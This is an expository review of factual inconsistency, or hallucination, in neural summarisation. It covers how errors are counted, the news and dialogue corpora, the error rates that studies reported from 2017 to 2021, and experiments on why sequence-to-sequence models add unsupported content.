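# Factual inconsistency in neural summarisation: measured error rates and the case of dialogue

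## Summaries, unsupported statements and how errors are counted

Automatic text summarisation uses a computer program to condense a text while keeping its main information. The original text, called the source, can be a news article, a chat between friends or a meeting transcript. Most research systems since the mid-2010s have been neural networks. Their summaries read well but can attribute an action to the wrong person or give a date that isn't in the source, and a reader who has only the summary cannot detect these errors.

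An extractive summary copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source. An abstractive summary may use new words, as a person's summary normally does. See, Liu and Manning (2017) point out in *Get To The Point* that copying ensures a baseline of grammar and accuracy. A copied sentence can still mislead, for example if it contains "he" and the summary omits the sentence that named him. Only abstractive summaries can paraphrase or generalise.

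Abstraction brings its own risk of error, which was already evident in early systems. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, trained a network to turn the first sentence of a news story into a headline. From a sentence in which Russia's defence minister called for a joint front for combating global terrorism, it produced "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". This headline acceptably replaces the minister with the country and "for combating" with "against". From a sentence in which the White House warned Iran of possible new sanctions, the same system produced "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work". Nearly every word comes from the source, but the headline has Iran giving the warning instead of receiving it.

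### How a sequence-to-sequence model writes

These systems are sequence-to-sequence models, which encode an input text and then generate an output text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The baseline model of See and colleagues is a clear example.

An encoder runs through the source and produces, for each token $i$, a vector $h_i$: a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A decoder then writes the summary. At step $t$ it has a state $s_t$, which depends on the words already written, and it computes a score for every source token:

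$$e_i^t = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b)$$

Training sets the values of $v$, $W_h$, $W_s$ and $b$ by raising the probability of each next word in a human-written summary. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $a_i^t$ that sum to one. These weights, called the attention distribution, determine how much each source token contributes to the next word. The weighted sum $h_t^* = \sum_i a_i^t h_i$ is the context vector. Two further layers use $h_t^*$ and $s_t$ to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary. For example, if the summary so far is "Germany", high weights on "victorious" and "win" in the source may make "beat" the likely next word.

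A fixed vocabulary causes trouble with rare names. On an article about the Nigerian president Muhammadu Buhari, the baseline replaced his name with a placeholder for unknown words, and it also had his administration confident of being able to "destabilize nigeria's economy". See and colleagues therefore added a way to copy. Their pointer-generator network computes a number $p_{gen}$ between 0 and 1 at each step and mixes two distributions:

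$$P(w) = p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w) + (1 - p_{gen}) \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} a_i^t$$

When $p_{gen}$ is near zero, the model almost always copies the next word from the source, using the attention weights to select it. This helps with names, but the model can still copy the right name into the wrong sentence.

A decoding method must still choose which words to write from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step and never goes back. Beam search extends the $K$ most probable partial summaries at each step and keeps the $K$ most probable results; See and colleagues used $K = 4$. Suppose a summary can begin with "Officials" (probability 0.5) or "Police" (0.4), and that the most probable continuation has probability 0.4 after "Officials" and 0.6 after "Police". Greedy decoding chooses "Officials" and ends with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of two keeps both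 openings and finds the more probable summary, which begins with "Police" and has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both methods search for probable text without checking it against the source.

Later models mostly replaced the recurrent networks of 2017 with Transformers, which are built on attention throughout, and many started from pretrained weights. BART, a common example, first learns to restore corrupted text from a large general corpus. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on pairs of sources and summaries. Large language models also write token by token, but they are pretrained on a far larger scale, and users typically prompt them with an instruction instead of fine-tuning them. The prompt may contain a few worked examples, as in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), where three chats with their summaries precede the chat to summarise.

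### Consistent, factual, intrinsic, extrinsic

A summary is factually consistent with its source, or faithful to it, when the source states or implies everything in the summary. A summary is factual when everything in it is true, whether or not the source supports it. A faithful summary can therefore be false if it repeats an error in the source, and a factual one can be unfaithful if it adds a true statement that the source doesn't support.

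Priya writes to her friend Dan that her sister Lena got the job in Canberra. Dan asks when Lena starts. Priya says March, and adds that she is driving down at the weekend to help Lena find a flat. Dan offers Priya his van. The summary "Lena starts a job in Canberra in March, and Priya is going there at the weekend to help her find a flat" is consistent with this chat. If Priya has misremembered and the job starts in April, the summary is false but still consistent with the chat.

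Now take three faulty summaries of the same chat:

- "Dan is driving to Canberra at the weekend to help Lena find a flat." Dan, the drive and the flat are all in the chat, but the summary combines them wrongly. This is an intrinsic error: it distorts or miscombines material found in the source.
- "Lena has got a nursing job in Canberra." Nothing in the chat bears on what the job is. This is an extrinsic error, one that adds material absent from the source. It might happen to be true.
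- "Lena has got a job in Canberra, the capital of Australia." The addition is true, and anyone can look it up. It is also absent from the chat, so it counts as extrinsic too.

"Hallucination" covers all three kinds. This use of the terms goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which reports a real case of the third kind. An article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London does not give the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and one model's output both correctly give it as 2016.

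Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that the source does not support when they are true and improve the summary, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on whether these are errors. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, observe that most of the literature treats such additions with caution because a reader cannot verify them from the source. They also warn that some papers treat the source as the "fact", and so use "factuality" to mean what others call faithfulness. For the same summaries, the error count will be lower if true additions are not counted as errors.

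Papers also differ in how they separate intrinsic from extrinsic errors. Ji and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, as do Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*. Maynez and colleagues instead classify errors by whether the material comes from the source. The two tests often give the same result, but not always. Maynez and colleagues count a summary that calls Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate" as an intrinsic error. The article does not confirm this description, so an annotator using the contradiction test could well call the error extrinsic. Ji and colleagues give the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source says 2019. This error is intrinsic under their definition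 because it contradicts the source, but it would probably be extrinsic under the other test because "2021" does not appear in the source passage. The split between the two types is therefore less reliable for comparing papers than the total.

### Three units of counting

Researchers have measured error rates in three ways. A summary-level rate is the share of summaries with at least one error. A sentence-level rate is the share of summary sentences that the source does not support. A fact-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that the source does not support.

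Longer summaries have more chances to go wrong. If a share $p$ of sentences is wrong, errors are independent, and each summary has $n$ sentences, then the share of summaries with an error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5% and $n$ = 5, this gives 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. One paper could therefore report errors in 5% of sentences and another in 23% of summaries for the same model on the same texts, and both would be correct. By the same formula, a summary-level rate of 30% corresponds to 30% of sentences if every summary is one sentence long, but only about 7% if every summary has five.

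The assumption that errors are independent is a simplification. They may well cluster, since a confusing source can cause errors in several sentences of the same summary. With five-sentence summaries and 5% of sentences wrong, the summary-level rate could be as low as 5%, if every sentence in the bad summaries is wrong, or as high as 25%, if no summary has more than one bad sentence. Converting one rate into the other exactly requires the individual judgements.

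Errors can also be counted per claim. If each of the five sentences contains three claims and 2% of claims are wrong, again independently, then about 6% of sentences and 26% of summaries contain an error.

Published evaluations count errors over units of different sizes. In *UniSumEval* (2024), annotators mark whether each sentence contains a factual error, and the faithfulness score is the proportion of correct sentences. A sentence with one wrong detail among four therefore counts the same as a sentence that is entirely wrong. *LongEval* (2023), which concerns long summaries, found their sentences overloaded with information and split them at conjunctions and punctuation, so its units are often clauses. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses still smaller units, because a label on a whole sentence may hide an error in one part of it. It uses a language model to break more than 10,000 human-labelled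 summary sentences into "atomic subclaims", without showing the model the source.

Checking a summary in smaller units locates errors more precisely, but the number of units, and therefore the error rate, depends on the person or program that splits the text. "Lena starts a job in Canberra in March" can be counted as one, two or three claims. If only the month is wrong, the fact-level error rate for that sentence is 100%, 50% or 33%.

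The reported error rate also depends on how annotators' judgements are combined. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark each summary, and counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in it as the same type of error. Accepting any single annotator's mark could only raise the rate. Their summaries are one sentence long, so the summary-level and sentence-level rates are the same.

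### ROUGE and the corpora

Most summarisation papers also report ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It measures how many words a machine summary shares with a reference summary, the human-written summary paired with the source. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts.

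ROUGE is calculated without the source. Suppose the reference is "Priya is driving to Canberra at the weekend". The false summary "Dan is driving to Canberra at the weekend" shares seven of its eight words and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.88. The true summary "Her sister will go there by car this weekend" shares only one word and gets 0.12. Huang and colleagues make the same criticism using negation, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but hardly changes the overlap. A high ROUGE score is therefore poor evidence that a summary is consistent.

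Most of the texts for the error counts come from nine corpora, three of which contain news. Gigaword, as Rush and colleagues prepared it, pairs the first sentence of an article with its headline. CNN/DailyMail pairs online articles with summaries of three or four sentences. XSum, from *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), uses the journalist's introductory sentence to each BBC article as the reference summary, which may therefore contain information that the rest of the article lacks.

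Two datasets contain everyday dialogue. *SAMSum Corpus* (Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues, 2019) introduces SAMSum, a set of messenger-style chats with short third-person summaries. *DialogSum* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) contains spoken-style conversations about topics such as work, shopping and travel.

Three more corpora consist of meetings. AMI contains 100 hours of recordings, and in about two thirds of it the participants play members of a fictitious design team (Carletta, 2006, *AMI Corpus Overview*). The task in *QMSum* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2021) is to answer particular queries about a meeting, and the corpus includes AMI's design meetings along with academic and parliamentary ones. *MeetingBank* (Hu, Ganter and colleagues, 2023) divides the meetings of six US city councils into segments and pairs each with a passage from the official minutes. The last corpus, *MediaSum* (Zhu,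 Liu and colleagues, 2021), pairs NPR and CNN interview transcripts with the broadcasters' overviews or topic descriptions.

| Corpus | Source–summary pairs | Average source length | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | about 4 million | 31 | 8 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 312,084 | 781 | 56 |
| XSum | 226,711 | 431 | 23 |
| SAMSum | 16,369 | 94 | 20 |
| DialogSum | 13,460 | 131 | about 24 |
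| AMI | 137 | 4,757 | 322 |
| QMSum | 1,808 | 9,070 | 70 |
| MeetingBank | 6,892 | 2,892 | 87 |
| MediaSum | 463,596 | 1,554 | 14 |

Lengths are in words or tokens, depending on the paper, so only large differences are meaningful. An average QMSum meeting is nearly a hundred times as long as an average SAMSum chat, though both are called dialogue. A model that does worse on meetings than on news may do so because meetings are longer, not because they are conversations. Summary length also affects the summary-level rate through the formula above. If 5% of sentences were wrong, that rate would be 5% on XSum and about 17% on CNN/DailyMail, only because CNN/DailyMail summaries are longer.

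Neither of the two everyday corpora, SAMSum and DialogSum, records spontaneous conversation. Linguists wrote the SAMSum chats in imitation of their own messaging, with one person writing each chat. DialogSum's conversations come from websites for learners of English and from listening exams, and Chen and colleagues corrected typos and grammatical mistakes before use. The false starts and interruptions of real speech can therefore explain little of summarisers' error rates on these corpora.

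## The first counts of factual errors in news summaries, 2017 to 2021

Papers on factual consistency often begin with the claim that about 30% of machine-written summaries contain factual errors. Huang and colleagues write "up to 30%" without naming a model or a corpus. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) gives "almost 30%" for one system and 25% for a group of later ones. These figures come from three studies of 100 to 300 summaries each. All three counted summaries with at least one error, but one covered eight-word headlines and the other two covered summaries of several sentences.

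### The studies behind the 30% figure

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, made the earliest of the three counts. They trained a standard attentional sequence-to-sequence model to write Gigaword headlines, and themselves judged its headlines for 100 sentences drawn at random from the test set. They labelled a headline "fake" if it did not match the facts in the source sentence, and "unclear" if it was too incomplete to judge. They found 68 faithful headlines, 27 fake and 5 unclear, and reported the fake ones as "nearly 30%" in their abstract. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the fake rate runs from about 19% to 36%.

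One source sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims had been postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme to return refugees to their homes. The model wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". This headline scored a ROUGE-1 of 0.57 despite misstating both what was postponed (the repatriation) and what the agency left (the scheme). Cao and colleagues noticed that the model tended to treat the words closest to a verb as its subject and object.

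Their paper also tests a remedy. A program extracts short statements of who did what from the source sentence, such as "repatriation was postponed friday", and a second encoder passes them to the decoder along with the sentence. On the same 100 sentences, this fact-aware model wrote 6 fake headlines, 7 unclear ones and 87 faithful ones. The drop from 27 to 6 is 78%, which the paper reports as 80%. The people who built the model also judged its output, so the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. Some headlines became less informative because the model sometimes used only one of several extracted statements. Its headline for a sentence about the space shuttle Atlantis leaving the Mir station after three days of tests mentioned only the separation.

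The 30% figure comes from Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*. They inspected 200 pairs of an article and a machine summary and found factual inconsistencies in 60. They chose both the articles and the abstractive models at random, and ignored other faults such as clumsy wording. In one summary, a teacher opened fire at a high school in Washington State, when in fact he had tackled the gunman. They thought that a reader could excuse some of the errors, but that many were serious.

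The paper doesn't identify which models wrote the 60 faulty summaries. It also compares ten abstractive systems on CNN/DailyMail, and the 200 summaries presumably come from these. A pooled error rate can hide large differences between systems.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, found such differences. They judged 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries from each of three systems, all of which are among the ten that Kryściński and colleagues compared:

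- The pointer-generator network of See and colleagues, with an added mechanism against repetition, made errors in 8% of its summaries.
- A "bottom-up" system, which first selects the source words that the model may copy, made errors in 25%.
- A system that picks out source sentences and rewrites them made errors in 26%.

Ji and colleagues report this result as 25% of summaries from state-of-the-art models, which fits only two of the three systems. The average over all three is about 20%.

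Crowdworkers saw the full article and marked each summary sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear. A sentence was incorrect if it contradicted the article or added information not in the article, and one incorrect sentence made the whole summary incorrect. Typical errors were wrong subjects or objects, confused numbers, misattributed quotations and hypothetical events reported as real. For example, one article said that new police cadets could be taking certain courses if a judge approved the training materials, but the summary said that the judge had approved them.

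Untrained workers can miss subtle errors, so Falke and colleagues first tested how many workers they needed. Two people from their laboratory labelled the 140 sentences of 50 summaries, and 14 crowdworkers labelled the same sentences. A statistical model combined the crowdworkers' labels, giving more weight to the reliable workers. Falke and colleagues then compared the combined labels with the laboratory's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, with a kappa of 0.74. Falke and colleagues used nine workers for the main count.

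The same paper contains a figure of 42.1% for the sentence-rewriting system, from a test of reranking. For that test, Falke and colleagues kept only articles where the system's five sampled summaries included both a correct and an incorrect one, so the figure isn't an error rate for the system's normal output.

### Unsupported material in XSum and its references

Error counts on XSum were much higher. Maynez and colleagues took 500 test articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, one from each of four models and the reference summary by the BBC journalist. Three annotators judged each summary, all fluent in English and practised from two pilot studies. They marked every stretch of words that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic, and a mark counted only if all three agreed on it.

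| Author of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network with topic information | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Journalist (reference summary) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

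All percentages are shares of the 500 summaries. BERT is a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. Some summaries contain both types of error, so the "either" column is smaller than the sum of the two columns before it.

Later papers have sometimes quoted figures from the wrong column. In *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization*, Meng Cao (2022) says that 64.1% of the BERT-based model's summaries contained hallucinations. That is the rate for extrinsic errors alone, and 73.1% of the summaries contained errors of either type.

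The last column comes from a second round of judgements, in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google Search. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Their table supports this for three of the models. For the BERT-based model, the share is just under 90%, since 64.1% of its summaries had extrinsic material and 6.6% had extrinsic material but were true. "Erroneous" is also a little too strong, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators found support for everything in it. The rest include summaries whose truth was disputed or could not be established.

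The second round covered 1,869 model summaries "marked with at least one" hallucination, or 93% of the 2,000 that the models wrote. The figure is 77% if annotators had to be unanimous. The higher figure presumably includes every summary in which at least one annotator marked a hallucination.

The journalists' own summaries had unsupported material in 76.9% of cases, a higher rate than for two of the four models. Each reference is the article's opening sentence, so a name or date that appeared only there looks like an addition, and the figure is therefore not an error rate for BBC journalists. Maynez and colleagues presumed the references to be true and did not check them. Even the intrinsic 7.4% can be harmless. For example, a journalist may write "President Obama" above an article that mentions Obama and the presidency without saying that he holds the office.

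A summary-level rate also does not measure how much of each summary is unsupported. The pointer-generator network and the BERT-based model had extrinsic errors in nearly the same share of summaries, but the three annotators together marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in the pointer-generator network's output and 9,302 in the BERT-based model's.

### Two news corpora under one set of rules

Maynez and colleagues argued that if hallucination is a problem on XSum, it must also be one for longer summaries, which are harder to write. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, tested both lengths with the same method. FRANK, their dataset, has human labels for 2,250 summaries: 1,250 from five models on CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from four models on XSum. Three crowdworkers, each of whom had passed a qualification test, judged every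 sentence in the context of its summary. If they found it wrong, they chose from seven types of error. Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate the types with a source text which says that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014:

- **Predicate error:** the regulator rejected the vaccine.
- **Entity error:** the regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine.
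- **Circumstance error:** the approval came in 2014.
- **Coreference error:** a sentence begins with "They", and the summary has not mentioned anyone the word could refer to.
- **Discourse link error:** scientists run the human trials first and sequence the virus's DNA afterwards, the reverse of the order in the source.
- **Out-of-article error:** China has begun trials of a vaccine, which the source does not mention.
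- **Grammatical error:** the sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning.

A sentence counted as wrong if a majority of the workers found an error in it, and a summary counted as wrong if it had at least one wrong sentence. By this standard, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries were wrong. As Maynez and colleagues expected, the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries also had errors, but less than half as often as the XSum summaries.

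The difference is even larger per sentence. CNN/DailyMail summaries in FRANK have about three sentences, so if errors are independent, a summary-level error rate of 43% means that about 17% of sentences contain an error. The rate per sentence on XSum is 92%, because each summary is a single sentence.

On CNN/DailyMail, a plain sequence-to-sequence model made errors in 74.8% of its summaries, the bottom-up system in 62.6%, BERTSum (a summariser built on BERT) in 27.2%, the pointer-generator network in 26.5% and BART in 23.8%. These figures are from the paper's full table of results; the body of the paper swaps those for BERTSum and BART. On XSum, the best model, which was also based on BERT, made errors in 83.7% of its summaries.

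Entity and coreference errors were the most common on CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article errors on XSum. Coreference errors made up a larger share for BART (33%) than for the plain sequence-to-sequence model (15%), since pretraining had mainly reduced errors within single statements. The true number of coreference errors may be higher, because workers who had just read the article easily overlooked a pronoun with nothing to refer to. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in about 70% of cases.

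| Study | Corpus and models | Summaries | Judges | What counted as an error | Unit of counting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Gigaword, one model | 100 | The researchers | Conflict with the facts in the source sentence | Headline | 27% |
| Kryściński and colleagues | Probably CNN/DailyMail, several abstractive models | 200 | The researchers | Factual inconsistency with the article | Summary | 30% |
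| Falke and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail, three models | 100 per model | Nine crowdworkers | Contradicted by the article or absent from it | Summary with a wrong sentence | 8%, 25% and 26% |
| Maynez and colleagues | XSum, four models | 500 per model | Three trained annotators, unanimous | Words that the article does not support | One-sentence summary | 73% to 79% |
| Maynez and colleagues | XSum, reference summaries | 500 | Three trained annotators, unanimous | Words that the article does not support | One-sentence summary | 77% |
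| Pagnoni and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail, five models | 1,250 | Three crowdworkers, majority | Any of the error types above | Summary with a wrong sentence | 43% (24% to 75% by model) |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | XSum, four models | 1,000 | Three crowdworkers, majority | Any of the error types above | One-sentence summary | 92% (84% to 97% by model) |

BART is among the newest models in the table, and large language models have since replaced all of them, so none of these rates measures how often a current system makes mistakes when summarising news.

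### Why the rates range from a quarter to over 90%

Much of the variation in error rates depends on how far a summary departs from the wording of its source. The pointer-generator network is the best example, because Pagnoni and colleagues evaluated it on both corpora. On CNN/DailyMail, where it copies long passages and often whole sentences, its error rate was close to BART's even though it had no pretraining. On XSum, which leaves little room for copying, 96.9% of its summaries contained factual errors.

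Falke and colleagues also attributed the gap in error rates between their three systems to abstraction. Overlap scores from Kryściński and colleagues, who compared each system's summaries with the first three sentences of the article, fit this explanation. On a version of ROUGE that counts shared runs of four words, the pointer-generator network scored 42 and the other two systems scored 30 each. Length does not explain the gap, since the pointer-generator's summaries were slightly longer than those of the bottom-up system, which made errors three times as often.

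Abstraction can also explain why headlines contain so many errors for their length. The 27% error rate on Gigaword is per sentence as well as per summary. The 25% that Falke and colleagues found for the bottom-up system is per summary, and corresponds to about 10% of sentences, given the 2.8 sentences per summary in their pilot. A sentence from the headline model was therefore almost three times as likely to be wrong, although the 27% and 25% figures have often appeared side by side.

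The training corpus matters separately from abstraction. Most XSum references contain something the article lacks, so a model trained on them can be expected to learn to add material too. The error types are consistent with this, as out-of-article errors made up 34% to 45% of each model's errors on XSum and 4% to 17% on CNN/DailyMail. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the corpus from that of abstraction, because XSum's references are also more abstractive.

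The rules for judging errors have a surprisingly large effect on measured error rates, and a difference of twenty points between two papers may have nothing to do with the models. FRANK's XSum summaries come from Maynez and colleagues' data and were produced by the same four models, yet the error rates in FRANK are 11 to 22 percentage points higher for every model. In FRANK, a majority of workers had only to agree that a sentence was wrong, whereas Maynez and colleagues needed three people to agree on a particular word and on the type of error. The gap is wider on CNN/DailyMail. Falke and colleagues found error rates of 8% for the pointer-generator network and 25% for the bottom-up system, while Pagnoni and colleagues found 26.5% and 62.6% in FRANK. Part of the reason is probably that FRANK counts stray pronouns and garbled grammar, which a worker might pass as "correct given the information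 in the article". The samples and the ways of combining labels also differed.

Counting true additions as errors made little difference to these models' error rates. Accepting them would lower the BERT-based model's rate on XSum from 73.1% to 65.3%, and the pointer-generator's from 75.3% to 72.7%. The rate for the reference summaries would fall from 76.9% to almost zero if the journalists' additions were true, as Maynez and colleagues presumed. The choice therefore matters more as models learn more facts about the world. *FaithBench* (2024), a later benchmark of summaries by large language models, still counts true statements as errors when the source doesn't support them. For example, if a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless counts as a hallucination.

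## Why sequence-to-sequence models add unsupported content: explanations tested from 2018 to 2022

Models may add unsupported content because they imitate reference summaries that often contain such content themselves, as in XSum. Other proposed causes are rewording, the decoder's general knowledge of language, and exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, since in some experiments researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the errors again, while in others they found only a correlation.

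### What the training loss rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, write it out for translation, and summarisers use the same formula. For a source $x$ and a reference with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

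Each term in the loss is small when the model gives the next reference token a high probability, given the source and the earlier reference tokens, whether or not the source supports that token. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives an example from Gigaword. The source sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system and mentions no day, but the headline ends with "Thursday". The model can reduce its loss on this headline by making "Thursday" more probable, and it is then likely to add days to other headlines too.

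Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 pairs in which the source never gives a person's age, that 700 of the references state one anyway, and that nothing in the sources indicates which. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to starting an age phrase at the point where one could come. The total loss at that point, using natural logarithms, is

$$-700 \log q - 300 \log (1 - q)$$

The loss is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it is about 611. A model with $q = 0.01$ would almost never add an age, but its loss would be about 3,227. The best-fitting model therefore gives an age phrase a probability equal to the share of references that contain one.

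Greedy decoding then raises the share of summaries with an age from 70% to 100%, because it always chooses the more probable option, and 0.7 is greater than 0.3. It also always writes the most common age, so if that is 34, every summary will include the age 34. If only 300 references had stated an age, greedy decoding would never write one. Beam search might leave the age out even when 70% of references state one. If 34 makes up 5% of the stated ages, the most probable continuation with an age has a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, compared with 0.3 for the continuation without one.

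Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, found such amplification in chatbots that answer from a supplied passage. Two linguists judged 200 human replies from the training corpus Wizard of Wikipedia and 200 replies from each model fine-tuned on it. Of the human replies, 62.0% contained content the passage did not support, compared with 68.5% of replies from a model based on BART and 81.2% of those from GPT-2, an early language model. The models used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the smallest set of most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 0.6. A word with probability 0.7 would be the only one in that set, so in the example above this method would also add an age every time.

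Models do not always amplify unsupported content, since the four XSum models that Maynez and colleagues examined had it about as often as the references did. A third chatbot, trained with special tokens that steer it towards supported replies, lowered the rate to 36.0%. However, 42.0% of its replies were supported but did not fit the conversation, mostly because they copied large parts of the passage.

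### Changing the references and the loss

If unsupported references cause errors, training without them should reduce the errors. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020) tested this on Gigaword in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*. They first asked three people to judge 1,000 sentence-headline pairs from the corpus. The source sentence supported only 70.3% of the headlines, while the full article supported 92.8%. Journalists had therefore rarely invented facts, and most of the missing ones were in the rest of the article, which the summarisation version of Gigaword leaves out.

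Matsumaru and colleagues used these judgements to train a classifier, which removed 29% of the training pairs as unsupported. To keep the training set the same size, they paired the removed sources with new headlines written by a model. A Transformer trained on the original data added "in Kashmir" to a headline about militants killing five men, although the source sentence contained no location. After training on the cleaned data, it left the location out. The researchers repeated the experiment on Japanese news, where the classifier removed about half the pairs.

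Kang and Hashimoto changed the loss instead. They classified 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% contained new facts. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the supported ones, because a model can't easily predict a fact that the source does not give. Their method, loss truncation, uses this difference to find bad references without a classifier:

1. Train on all the data for a while. Early losses say little about which references are bad, and even an unsupported headline contains useful information about how headlines are written.
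2. Keep a running estimate of how losses are distributed over the last 10,000 examples.
3. From then on, skip every example whose loss is above a chosen percentile.

On Gigaword they skipped the 60% of examples with the highest losses, so they must also have discarded many supported headlines.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, worked with single words. They trained a detector on 2,000 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and used it to mark unsupported words in the training references. BART then trained on the references with the marked words left out of the loss:

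$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $M_t$ is 0 for a marked word and 1 for any other. The model still receives the marked words as context but is not trained to predict them.

| Study | Change | Model and corpus | Human measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumaru and colleagues | Unsupported headlines replaced | Transformer, Gigaword | Truthful headlines, one judge, 109 headlines | 77.1% | 85.3% |
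| Matsumaru and colleagues | Unsupported headlines replaced | Transformer, Japanese news | Truthful headlines, one judge, 109 headlines | 89.9% | 92.7% |
| Kang and Hashimoto | Loss truncation, plus selection of probable outputs | Recurrent network, Gigaword | Average rating of factual accuracy by crowdworkers | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Goyal and Durrett | Loss truncation | BART, XSum | "Factual" judgements, seven judges, 50 summaries | 37.4% | 39.1% |
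| Goyal and Durrett | Unsupported words left out of the loss | BART, XSum | "Factual" judgements, seven judges, 50 summaries | 37.4% | 46.5% |

All the changes are in the expected direction, but some are small. Matsumaru and colleagues gained nine more truthful headlines in English and three more in Japanese, and the Japanese gain could easily be chance. Their judge did not rate a model trained on filtered data alone, but the classifier did. The share of Gigaword headlines it accepted rose from 85.8% to 91.5% with filtering and to 93.6% with the replacement headlines. These figures cover 10,000 headlines but probably overstate the improvement, because the same classifier selected the training data.

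Kang and Hashimoto's rating of 3.79 reflects both loss truncation and a sampling step, in which they generated many headlines and kept one from the most probable tenth. They did not have crowdworkers rate the factual accuracy of headlines produced without the sampling step. In Goyal and Durrett's comparison, loss truncation had little effect on XSum.

Goyal and Durrett's word-level method provides the clearest evidence that reference summaries with unsupported content cause errors in a pretrained model. With this method, the share of summaries with an error, according to their detector, fell from 74.0% to 61.4%. One reason most summaries still had an error may be that the experiment started from a version of BART already fine-tuned on XSum, so the model had learned from the unsupported content. The detector also misses some unsupported words and marks some supported ones.

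### When errors appear during training

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, examined BART and PEGASUS, another pretrained Transformer, at ten points during fine-tuning. They used XSum, CNN/DailyMail and the NPR part of MediaSum. At each point the model summarised 800 sources, and Goyal and Durrett's detectors estimated the share of sentences with errors. Error rates rose as training went on, although the researchers had expected most errors to come early and then decline.

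BART and PEGASUS both began by copying heavily. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's copying dropped suddenly about 30% of the way through training, and its error rate jumped at the same point. PEGASUS changed gradually, with errors rising as copying fell. On MediaSum, error rates also rose as copying fell.

On XSum, BART's summaries were as abstractive as the references after 10% of training, and those of PEGASUS after about 30%. Copying then levelled off, but errors kept rising. Over the same period BART's ROUGE-1 score improved from 41.9 to 44.7, so anyone tracking only ROUGE would have missed the rise in errors. Since the amount of copying no longer changed, more rewording can't explain these later errors. They are what one would expect if the model was learning from unsupported content in the references.

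The probabilities of individual words support this interpretation. One reference summary, about a security alert at a political party's offices, contains the word "package", which the article supports, and the word "Party", which it does not. BART gave "package" a high probability early in training, while the probability of "Party" rose later and stayed lower.

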